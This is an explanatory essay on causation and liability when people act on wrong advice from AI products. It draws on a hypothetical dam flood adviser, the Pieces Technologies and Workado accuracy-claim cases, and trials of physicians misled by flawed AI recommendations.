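# Reliability Claims for AI Products and Whether AI Can Be Said to Have Caused a Catastrophe

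## Reliability claims, reliance on advice, and what it means to cause a harm

A reliability claim is a statement by a maker or seller about how often, or under what conditions, a product works correctly. It can be a number, a product name or a promise. Such claims matter a good deal for advisory AI, which produces recommendations, rankings, summaries or answers that people use to make decisions. Doctors, military planners and ordinary chatbot users all act on such output. When the output is wrong and people come to harm, lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether the AI or the person who acted on it caused the harm. The maker's claims are part of that disagreement because they are one reason the person relied on the output.

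In a hypothetical case that illustrates the distinctions, a company sells an AI flood adviser to the authority that runs a dam above a town. Its brochure calls the adviser "99.9% reliable". One night, during a heavy storm, the adviser recommends keeping the spillway gates shut. The operator on duty agrees and keeps them shut. By morning the reservoir has overtopped the dam and flooded the town. If she had opened the gates that evening, the water would have stayed within the river's banks.

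The brochure can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose the adviser makes one recommendation an hour, or 8,760 a year, and nine of them are wrong. The adviser is then right 99.9% of the time. But if all nine errors fall within the year's 175 hours of heavy storm, it is wrong about one time in twenty when the gates matter.

### Four questions about one flood

People who argue over such a flood are often answering different questions. These include whether the adviser's output contributed at all, whether it was *the* cause out of everything that contributed, who deserves blame, and who is liable, meaning who owes compensation or a penalty. A reasonable person could conclude without contradiction that the output contributed but was not *the* cause, that nobody deserves blame, and that the vendor is liable.

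Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, deliberately set a low bar for causal responsibility by requiring only that a factor be a cause of the event, not the only or most important one. This lets them avoid having to identify the main cause, when there is rarely just one. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines a drunk eighteen-year-old who dies in a one-car crash. Many people will point to the drinking, a road engineer to the sharp curve, a politician to the legal drinking age, and a psychologist to the young man's recent break-up. Each chooses the factor that their own community could change next time. After the flood, a hydrologist and a software engineer could disagree in the same way while accepting the same facts.

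Something can cause a harm without being morally or legally responsible for it, as the storm did when it helped to flood the town. The AI adviser is similar. As Porter and colleagues argue, an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, so it is not a moral agent, and no legal system counts it as a legal person. Showing that the adviser contributed to the harm therefore does not settle who is to blame or liable, and the inquiry must also examine the people and institutions that built, sold, bought and used it.

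A party can also be liable for a harm without having caused it. In *Causation in the Law*, a draft encyclopedia entry, the legal philosopher John Gardner points out that the law sometimes makes one party answer for what another person or thing caused. Employers answer for their employees' wrongs, and owners sometimes answer for their animals or machines, whether or not they contributed to the harm themselves.

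### Three tests for a contribution

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test in both Anglo-American criminal law and tort, the law of civil wrongs. If the operator would have opened the gates had the adviser been silent, the advice is a but-for cause of the flood, as are her decision and the storm.

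This test can be hard to apply because it requires proof of what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who destroyed a life preserver on a tug before a crewman fell overboard and drowned. Showing that this caused the death requires proof that someone would have thought to throw the life preserver and would have thrown it far enough. The test has a deeper problem when either of two factors would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Neither fire was necessary, so under this test neither was a cause, a conclusion that courts have consistently refused to accept.

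The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a fix, which the legal scholar Richard Wright later worked out in detail under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this sufficient-set test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without it. Each of the two fires passes, because each belongs to a sufficient set that leaves out the other. In the dam case, the set might contain the storm, the full reservoir, the recommendation and an operator willing to follow it. The recommendation passes because the other conditions in the set would not have flooded the town without it.

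The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a more formal approach, in an account published in 2005. It begins with a model: a list of variables (did the adviser recommend "shut"? did the operator follow it?) and equations for how each depends on the others. Within that model, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome under these conditions:

- The factor and the outcome both happened.
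- There is some setting of the other variables, possibly different from the real one, under which changing the factor changes the outcome.
- With the factor left as it was, the outcome still occurs under that setting, even if one puts steps along the path from factor to outcome back to their real values.
- The factor has no idle parts, so "the advice plus a sneeze" does not qualify.

Roughly, this is the but-for test with limited permission to vary the surrounding circumstances. Halpern explains the limit with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw fails the but-for test, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, but it passes the Halpern–Pearl test once we imagine Billy not throwing. We can't make Billy's throw a cause by imagining that Suzy didn't throw, because his rock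 never hit the bottle. If we restore that fact, the bottle stays whole even though he threw.

All this depends on the model, and Halpern considers that dependence a virtue. If the model has no variable for smoking, analyzing it cannot show that smoking caused a cancer. Likewise, an accident report that lists only the storm, the recommendation and the gates cannot show that a sales brochure played a part.

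### Three changes to the story

If the operator would have misjudged the storm and kept the gates shut without any adviser, the advice fails the but-for test. Under the other two tests, the result depends on how she reached her decision. If she took the recommendation without working the problem through, the advice is like Suzy's rock. It produced the decision, and her own poor judgment was only an unused backup, so both tests count the advice as a cause. If she had already decided at six o'clock and the recommendation arrived at seven and went unread, the advice is like Billy's rock, and the Halpern–Pearl account excludes it.

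The sufficient-set test can also exclude the unread advice, but only with an added condition. Halpern objects that the test has no definition of "sufficient". In an example he takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Drinking the poisoned tea seems sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause of Pamela's death. Wright answers that Pamela must also have been alive when the poison took effect. Halpern asks where such additions stop, and whether the set must also include her lack of natural immunity and the fact that nobody gave her an antidote. At the dam, the matching condition is that the operator was still undecided when the advice reached her. That seems a fair requirement, and a log of when she opened the recommendation would be good evidence of whether she met it.

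Suppose a second, independent adviser also recommended "shut", and either recommendation alone would have persuaded her. As in the example of the two fires, neither recommendation is a cause under the but-for test, but both are causes under the sufficient-set test and the Halpern–Pearl account. If both products run on the same underlying model, however, they are not independent, and a single defect in that model may have produced both recommendations. If neither would have appeared without the defect, then the defect is a but-for cause even though neither recommendation is.

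Finally, suppose a gauge on the dam read above the level at which the operating manual calls for open gates, and the operator ignored it. She would have opened the gates if she had received good advice or if she had heeded the gauge. The flood required both the bad advice and her disregard of the gauge, so all three tests count each as a cause. Anyone who argues that her disregard means the AI did not cause the flood has switched from asking what contributed to the flood to asking which cause to name.

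Halpern addresses that question with a refinement, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, that ranks situations by how normal they are. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what rules and morals require. A factor counts as a cause only if changing it leads to a situation at least as normal as the real one. In his example, a hospital has a hundred doctors, and none of them treats a sick patient. Only the doctor assigned to the patient counts as a cause of his staying ill, because doctors normally treat their own patients and not those of other doctors.

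Ignoring a gauge in breach of the manual is abnormal in this sense, which favours naming the operator as the cause. But an error from an adviser advertised as 99.9% reliable is also abnormal by the vendor's own standard. Halpern notes that a seat belt weaker than the law requires could count as a cause of a death, whereas people would attribute the death to the circumstances if a compliant belt broke under extreme force. He also notes that contract terms have the force of a norm. A reliability figure written into a contract could plausibly act as a norm too, so a claim of high reliability may make it easier to name the product as the cause when it fails. Experiments can test how ordinary people make this choice.

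### How much of a cause?

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a measure of degree to the yes-or-no answers given so far. A factor's degree of responsibility is 0 if it is not a cause and 1/(*k* + 1) if it is, where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor makes the difference by itself.

With two independent advisers, one change (silencing the other adviser) makes the first decisive, so *k* is 1 and each has degree 1/2. If the operator would have kept the gates shut only when both agreed, each recommendation was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1.

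Chockler and Halpern use the example of an election with eleven voters. The same reasoning applies directly to a flood adviser that polls eleven forecasting models and reports the majority view. If the vote for "shut" is 11–0, five models have to switch before any one of the remaining six becomes decisive, so each model's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six models in the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1.

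| Change to the story | But-for test | Sufficient-set test | Halpern–Pearl account | Degree of responsibility of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator would have erred anyway, but acted on the advice | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | 1 or 1/2 |
| Operator had already decided when the advice came | Not a cause | Not a cause, with the extra condition | Not a cause | 0 |
| Second adviser gave the same advice | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | 1/2 |
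| Operator ignored a contrary gauge | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 |

The "1 or 1/2" in the top row has a parallel in Suzy's case. Her degree is 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If holding that fixed is unreasonable, given his perfect aim, we have to imagine him not throwing at all, and her degree is 1/2.

A court could not use these numbers as percentages of damages, because they do not add up to 1. They total 6 for the six decisive models in the 6–5 case and a little under 2 for the eleven models in the unanimous case. Halpern himself calls the definition naive and mentions alternatives in which the number falls faster as *k* grows, or in which some factors get more weight than others.

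Blame also depends on what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to bear, averaged over the situations they consider possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Degree of blame can also be calculated from what a person *should* have known. If a doctor prescribes a drug without having heard of its fatal side effect, she has no blame based on what she knew, but a great deal based on what she should have known if the effect is well documented. The measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so it captures only part of what we ordinarily mean by blame.

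### Foreseeability and the intervening act

Any event has many contributing causes, including remote ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. Courts therefore add a second stage, which lawyers call proximate or legal cause, to decide which contributions count.

One common test at this stage is foreseeability, meaning whether the defendant, when acting, could have foreseen that the act would cause this harm. Some jurisdictions ask only whether the defendant could have foreseen the event that came between the act and the harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that American courts now tend not to hold a developer liable for a third party's misuse of its product if that misuse was unforeseeable. They also call foreseeability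 a "nebulous and pliable" concept, and expect different states to reach different results. The dam vendor has a harder case to make than a developer whose model is misused by criminals, because the operator used the product for its intended purpose and the brochure encouraged her to do so.

The other idea is the intervening act, a later human choice that may stop the law from tracing a harm back to an earlier cause. In a standard example given by Halpern, Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne's spill is still a cause of the fire. But if Bob throws the cigarette in out of malice, the law no longer treats her as a cause.

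A later human choice can break the chain of causation where a gust of wind might not. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, traces this doctrine to the view that if my will governs an act, the act is mine and cannot also be yours. The jurist Glanville Williams, who defended the doctrine, conceded that it was not a scientific theory and that human behaviour plainly has causes, but he thought the law should still treat a competent adult's will as a fresh starting point. The House of Lords agreed in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a drug user had injected himself under no pressure from the defendant. The usual formula requires the later choice to be "free, deliberate and informed".

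The operator's choice was free and deliberate, but it may not have been informed. She knew she was keeping the gates shut, but she had a false belief about how dangerous that was. A similar question arose in *Field*, another English case, where the defendant wanted a man dead and plied him with whisky. The Court of Appeal accepted that the victim's choice to drink was not informed, because he didn't know of the plan to kill him. The court compared him to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds the comparison unconvincing, since the victim knew what whisky was, but it accepts the reasoning for the swimmer, whose false belief concerns the danger itself. The dam operator is much closer to the swimmer, because she was advised that shut gates were safe and the brochure described how far she could trust that advice.

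The comparison is limited because the false friend was lying, whereas the vendor may have believed its brochure. Gardner notes that criminal courts treat a deceived person as an "innocent agent", little more than a mechanism the deceiver uses, and it would be a stretch to say this of an honest seller's customer. But he also suggests that, whether or not they lie, people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. A vendor's recommendation gives customers a reason to use the product, and a reliability figure strengthens that reason.

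In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a later act breaks the causal chain only if the actor's motive did not come from the defendant and the act was highly culpable, which usually means intentional, sometimes reckless, and never merely negligent. An operator who follows the advice in good faith meets neither condition. If she read the gauge, understood it and ignored it, the vendor could at least argue that she was reckless. The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the "free, deliberate and informed" formula. As *Novus Actus and Beyond* reports, he held that the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less it does to cut off the earlier cause, however voluntary it may be. Following advice from a product bought to give it is highly expectable, so on his view it does little to cut off the earlier cause.

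### How the reliability claim enters the chain

The advice and the claim about its reliability are separate candidate causes of the flood. The claim can contribute to the flood in three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

The claim may lead people to adopt the product. If the authority bought the adviser because of the 99.9% figure, then without the figure there would have been no adviser at the dam and no bad advice. This is a loose but-for connection, which lawyers can tighten by asking whether the negligent part of the conduct made a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speeding train that reached a certain spot just as a tree fell there. Driving the train was necessary for the collision, but speeding, the negligent part, arguably was not, since other speeds above the limit would also have avoided the tree. Similarly, if the authority would still have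 bought the adviser had the brochure said "99.9% overall, about 95% in heavy storms", then the misleading part of the claim did not cause the harm by prompting the purchase. Procurement records might show whether the authority would have bought it anyway.

The claim may also reduce checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when one's own checking would have done better. A high advertised figure could plausibly increase this bias, and lead managers to think checks are a waste of money. Suppose an adviser is wrong one time in twenty, and an engineer who reviews every storm recommendation catches nine errors in ten. One recommendation in two hundred is then a bad one that gets through. If the authority reads the brochure and moves the engineer to other work, that rises to one in twenty. The increase would be tenfold even if the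 adviser were exactly as good as advertised, so a true claim can also make a flood more likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls removing a safeguard in this way "double prevention". An example is stopping a lifeguard from saving a swimmer, and the encyclopedia reports that courts often, though not always, treat this as causing the death. Finding out how much a stated accuracy figure changes people's checking in practice requires empirical evidence, which a definition of causation can't provide.

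The last way the claim could matter is by affecting fault. If it made relying on the adviser reasonable, the operator is less to blame for doing so, but her contribution to the flood is unchanged.

The gauge example shows how much the operator's initial estimate of the adviser's reliability matters. Suppose the gauge reads high 99% of the time when the gates should open, and falsely reads high 1% of the time when they should stay shut. An operator who believes the brochure starts with a 0.1% chance that the advice is wrong, and the high reading raises this to about 9%. An operator who knows the adviser's record in storms starts at 5% and ends at about 84%. If wrong advice would lead to a flood and her decision determines the outcome, these probabilities are also her degrees of blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition, 0.09 based on the brochure and 0.84 based on the storm record. The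 town's lawyer would argue that she should have known the record, while her own lawyer would ask who had kept it from her. Even a 9% chance of flooding a town is probably enough to require a phone call, so the brochure's claim reduces her fault but doesn't remove it.

This works against the tendency, which Porter and colleagues warn about, for the human nearest to an accident to absorb the blame for a much wider failure. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". But taking blame off the operator does not automatically put it on anyone else. If the vendor tested the adviser carefully and honestly overlooked the clustering of errors in storms, a machine may have contributed to a flood for which nobody seems to meet the conditions of blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Porter and colleagues insist that responsibility must still trace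 back to people and institutions somewhere in the system's life. Compensation can be awarded before that question is settled because, as Gardner's entry points out, the law can make a party bear the risk of a harm it did not cause.

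## Pieces Technologies: a hospital AI sold on a stated error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that reads a patient's electronic record and drafts a summary of the patient's condition and treatment for staff. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the Attorney General of Texas, announced a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims. According to his office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false content that an AI system states with confidence. The error rate claimed for the imaginary flood adviser, one in a thousand, was a hundred times higher.

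A year earlier, in August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", or one in a thousand. The company said it guaranteed its low rate by contract, and its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said it was on track for less than one severe error in a million. The hundredfold drop from the 2023 figure to the one in the settlement could be due to better software or a narrower definition of "severe", and a hospital would need to know which.

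Paxton's investigators found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. His press release gives no measured error rate of its own and names no injured patient. The dispute was only about the claim, so nobody had to show that a bad summary had changed anyone's care. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid none. It signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", agreeing to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. It must also tell customers how the products could lead to harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

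Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said the assurance never mentioned safety and dealt only with how the company reported hallucinations under its own severity-ranking system. It added that the industry had no common system for ranking errors in hospital summaries. Neither Pieces's statement nor the attorney general's press release gave the number of summaries checked, so an outsider can't tell from them who was right.

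The assurance runs for five years, though Pieces could ask the state to rescind it after one. According to a summary of Fast Company's *AI in healthcare is entering a new era of accountability*, the investigation prompted a detailed review, after which Pieces improved its models, documentation and safeguards. In September 2025 another Texas company, Smarter Technologies, bought Pieces for an undisclosed price. When Smarter Technologies (2025) announced the purchase, it also launched SmarterNotes, a product it said would ensure that "every note is accurate". Taken literally, that promise is stronger than a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000, though it includes no number.

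### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose reviewers check *n* independent summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This 95% upper bound on the error rate is often called the "rule of three".

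If reviewers check 10,000 summaries and find no severe errors, the result supports a claim of no more than 3 severe errors in 10,000, which is thirty times the rate Pieces advertised. To support the advertised rate of 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they find one, they would have to check about 474,000 in total.

Researchers at the AI company Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-written summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. Those clinicians were sorting every error into categories, and a reviewer looking only for severe errors would be faster, but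 even five minutes per summary would add up to more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss a severe error. If they catch only half, the 300,000 becomes 600,000.

The assumption that errors are independent is harder to meet, because software that misreads something in a patient's record for one summary may well repeat the mistake in the next. Pieces's first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. At that ratio, 300,000 summaries would cover fewer than 22,000 patients. In the extreme case where each patient's summaries are either all sound or all wrong, finding no errors would support a claimed error rate no lower than about 1 in 7,000.

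Heavy use can't replace this checking. Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, but a summary counts as evidence only if someone competent compared it with the record. In the 2023 announcement, a chief medical officer at a hospital using the software cited clinicians' low edit percentage as a sign of its quality. But clinicians also make few edits when they have stopped reading closely.

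### What a true average can hide

If the advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 was correct, 10 million summaries would contain about 100 severe errors. How dangerous those errors are depends on several things the rate leaves out, including what counts as "severe".

Vendors write their own definitions of a serious error. Abridge, which also makes clinical documentation software, classes an unsupported statement as "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably worsen care or has a non-trivial chance of leading to substantial harm. TORTUS, whose software drafts notes for doctors, counts an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. Two companies could apply such definitions to the same summaries and honestly advertise different rates. News reports can also omit the qualifier, as D Magazine did when it described Pieces's 2023 figure as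 the share of summaries with errors rather than severe errors.

An error rate also needs a unit, such as errors per sentence or per summary. In TORTUS's own evaluation, 1.47% of AI-written sentences contained hallucinations. Respan, an AI software vendor, reports that 44% of those were major, or about 0.65% of all sentences. If a summary has twenty sentences and errors fall independently, about one summary in eight would contain a major hallucination. TORTUS was testing experimental set-ups, so this is weak evidence about any product on sale, but it shows how much smaller a per-sentence rate looks than a per-summary one. In the same evaluation, the AI left out 3.45% of what it should have included. Hallucination rates do not count omissions, even though leaving a penicillin allergy out of an otherwise accurate summary could kill a patient.

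Errors clustered during storms in the dam example, and Respan reports something similar in TORTUS's results, where the treatment plan section of the note was a hot spot. Suppose that 5% of the 10 million summaries concern very complex patients, and that 90 of the 100 severe errors fall among them. The rate is then about 1 in 5,600 for complex patients and 1 in 950,000 for everyone else. A vendor that checked 300,000 summaries of simple cases would have about a 73% chance of finding no severe errors. It would then have met the rule of three but learned almost nothing about the patients most at risk. A doctor needs the conditional rate, meaning the rate for patients similar to the one being treated.

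For catastrophes, what matters most is whether the errors happen together. If 100 hospitals each receive 100,000 of the 10 million summaries and the 100 severe errors are unrelated, each hospital gets about one, at a different time and of a different kind. But a software update could make the product misstate the dose of a common blood thinner, so that all 100 errors appear on the same night, one at each hospital. The average would still be 1 in 100,000, and because each ward would see only one odd dose, perhaps only the vendor could notice the pattern. A shared fault like this can harm as many people as the product reaches before someone turns it off, while an unrelated error harms at most a few patients.

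Checking more summaries does little to rule out a shared fault, because summaries written on a day when the software is working will all be free of it. For this purpose, the unit to count in the rule of three is closer to the day, or the software version, than to the summary. To show that such a fault occurs on fewer than one day in a thousand, a vendor would need about 3,000 days of operation without one, or more than eight years, and each major update would weaken the evidence from earlier days. Vendors can look for shared faults in other ways, such as trying an update at one hospital first, but a buyer cannot learn from a "severe hallucination rate" whether they do.

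### The reader as part of the system

Hospital staff can correct errors when they read the summaries, so the rate of errors that affect care depends on the staff as well as the software. Suppose the software makes one severe error per thousand summaries, the maximum rate Pieces stated in 2023, and wary clinicians catch 90% of these errors at first. After some months without trouble, they trust the product, read faster and catch 50%.

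| Per million summaries | Severe errors in drafts | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 90% | 100 (1 in 10,000) |
| Once users trust the product | 1,000 | 50% | 500 (1 in 2,000) |
| Same trust, software twice as good | 500 | 50% | 250 (1 in 4,000) |

The software is the same in the first two rows, but five times as many errors get through in the second. In the last row the software makes far fewer errors, but patients are still worse off than in the first. The vendor would have to cut its errors to a fifth to offset the lost attention. The catch rates are invented, but trials of doctors using AI advice have measured how people respond when the advice is wrong.

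A catch rate for all errors may also overstate how well readers catch the severe ones. Abridge's guidance treats subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, as especially severe, and a hurried reader is likely to miss them.

Pieces attributed its low error rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", along with several automated methods. If people at Pieces corrected some drafts before anyone counted the errors, the advertised rate describes the software and those people together. Selling that combination is fine, but the rate would no longer be accurate if the company cut back on supervisors as its business grew.

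As at the dam, a wrong dose in a summary and a doctor's failure to catch it could both be causes of a later injury. The 1-in-100,000 figure could also be a cause if it had led the hospital to cut back its checking. The settlement addresses that last risk by requiring Pieces to make sure staff know how far to rely on the product. Paxton said that hospitals must also consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their employees.

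### Workado: 98.3% on the wrong kind of text

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company, in which the claimed and measured accuracy figures are both public. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mostly to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

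According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model in Workado's product for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. They also published results for non-academic text, which was mostly what Workado's customers submitted. On that text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognized only 53.2% of AI-written text.

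Workado's problem was different from the one facing Pieces. A thousand examples are enough to check a claim of 98.3% to within about 0.8 of a percentage point. But Workado relied on a test that did not resemble its customers' use, and a bigger test of the same kind would not have helped.

The FTC was also imprecise with numbers in its own press release, which gave the product's accuracy on general text as 53% and quoted an official who said it "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, while overall accuracy was 74.5%. If both figures come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human writing, whereas a coin toss would clear about half. The 53% is still the right figure for a customer who wants to know whether a detector would flag an AI-written advertisement, but a student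 afraid of a false accusation would care more about the 96%.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the twenty-year order final in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work without reliable evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" (FTC, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order*, 2025). As proposed, the order also required the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The order sets no minimum number of tests, but the rule of three gives one for very low error rates.

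### Enforcement in late 2026

The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI but still pursues false accuracy claims. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the agency now rejects the idea that a tool is unlawful merely because someone might use it to deceive. This resembles the legal reasoning about intervening acts, since any deception would have come from Rytr's users. Workado, by contrast, made its accuracy claim itself.

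In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. According to DiResta's summary, a wrong output does not necessarily raise a legal problem by itself, but a company can deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are. A claim like Pieces's would clearly fall under that rule if it were false. Most of the proposal concerns companies that steer their systems away from accurate answers for undisclosed reasons, and the FTC also used it to argue that federal law overrides some state AI laws. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That objection is much weaker against a rule about stated error rates, because a regulator can compare a rate with test results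 without deciding contested questions. The comment period closed on July 31, and in mid-October the trade site Everything-PR (2026) still listed the statement as a proposal.

The FTC also polices what companies tell business customers, which include hospitals. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) finds that many of the agency's recent cases over exaggerated AI claims involve business customers, and that the same standards of evidence apply to them. In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalized orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms pay $930,000 in total for selling an "AI-powered" advertising service that did not do what they had claimed.

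Everything-PR notes that the largest judgments have come from promises about earnings. The FTC won an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold AI-related business opportunities, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. Pieces and Workado settled their accuracy cases without paying a penalty, though Workado could face a penalty of up to $53,088 for each future violation of its order, such as another unsupported accuracy claim.

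## Doctors who follow or overrule AI advice

Texas settled with Pieces without having to show that a wrong summary had changed anyone's care. A patient who sues over a misdiagnosis usually has to show that the AI's error changed their care, which means proving what the doctor would have decided without the AI. Researchers can estimate this for a group of doctors, but they can rarely know it for one doctor and one patient.

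Suppose 100 doctors diagnose a case unaided and 10 get it wrong. Another 100 read wrong AI advice first, and 25 get it wrong. If the doctors were assigned to the groups at random, about 10 in the second group would have erred anyway. The wrong advice then accounts for about 15 of the 25 errors, or 60%. This is a minimum, because bad advice occasionally makes a doctor stop and think. If it led two doctors who would otherwise have erred to the right diagnosis, it must have misled 17 others for the total to reach 25, and its share rises to 68%.

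These figures don't show which 15 of the 25 patients the advice harmed. Civil courts normally ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so at 60% all 25 could win on the statistics alone, including the ten whose doctors would have erred anyway. If only 19 doctors had erred, the share would be 9 in 19, or 47%, and all 19 patients would lose, including the nine the advice had harmed.

A record of the doctor's opinion before she saw the advice would be much better evidence. Her memory may also be useful. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI use improved accuracy for 65 of them and worsened it for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They seem to have noticed the AI's influence, but not whether it made them more accurate. But a doctor who is being sued has a reason to exaggerate the AI's role.

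### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

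Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, they lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. The errors misled doctors even though they had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

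The doctors' top diagnosis was wrong in 23.9% of cases in the group given advice with planted errors and 9.5% in the group given error-free advice, almost the same rates as in the example above. Doctors without AI advice might have been wrong more than 9.5% of the time. In court, a patient who argues that the hospital should never have used the AI needs that unaided rate, whereas one who argues that the product was defective can compare it with a product that worked. Wrong advice can do harm by either standard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

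An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, found that experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were in effect a reliability claim made by demonstration, but every group saw them, so it isn't clear how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy.

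Warnings can help if they are specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them containing planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The light seems more likely, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't help a doctor decide which recommendation to doubt.

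### When the AI makes its own mistakes

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what doctors thought before they saw the advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question they then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the published figures are detailed enough to sort all 736 answers:

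| | AI was right (644) | AI was wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
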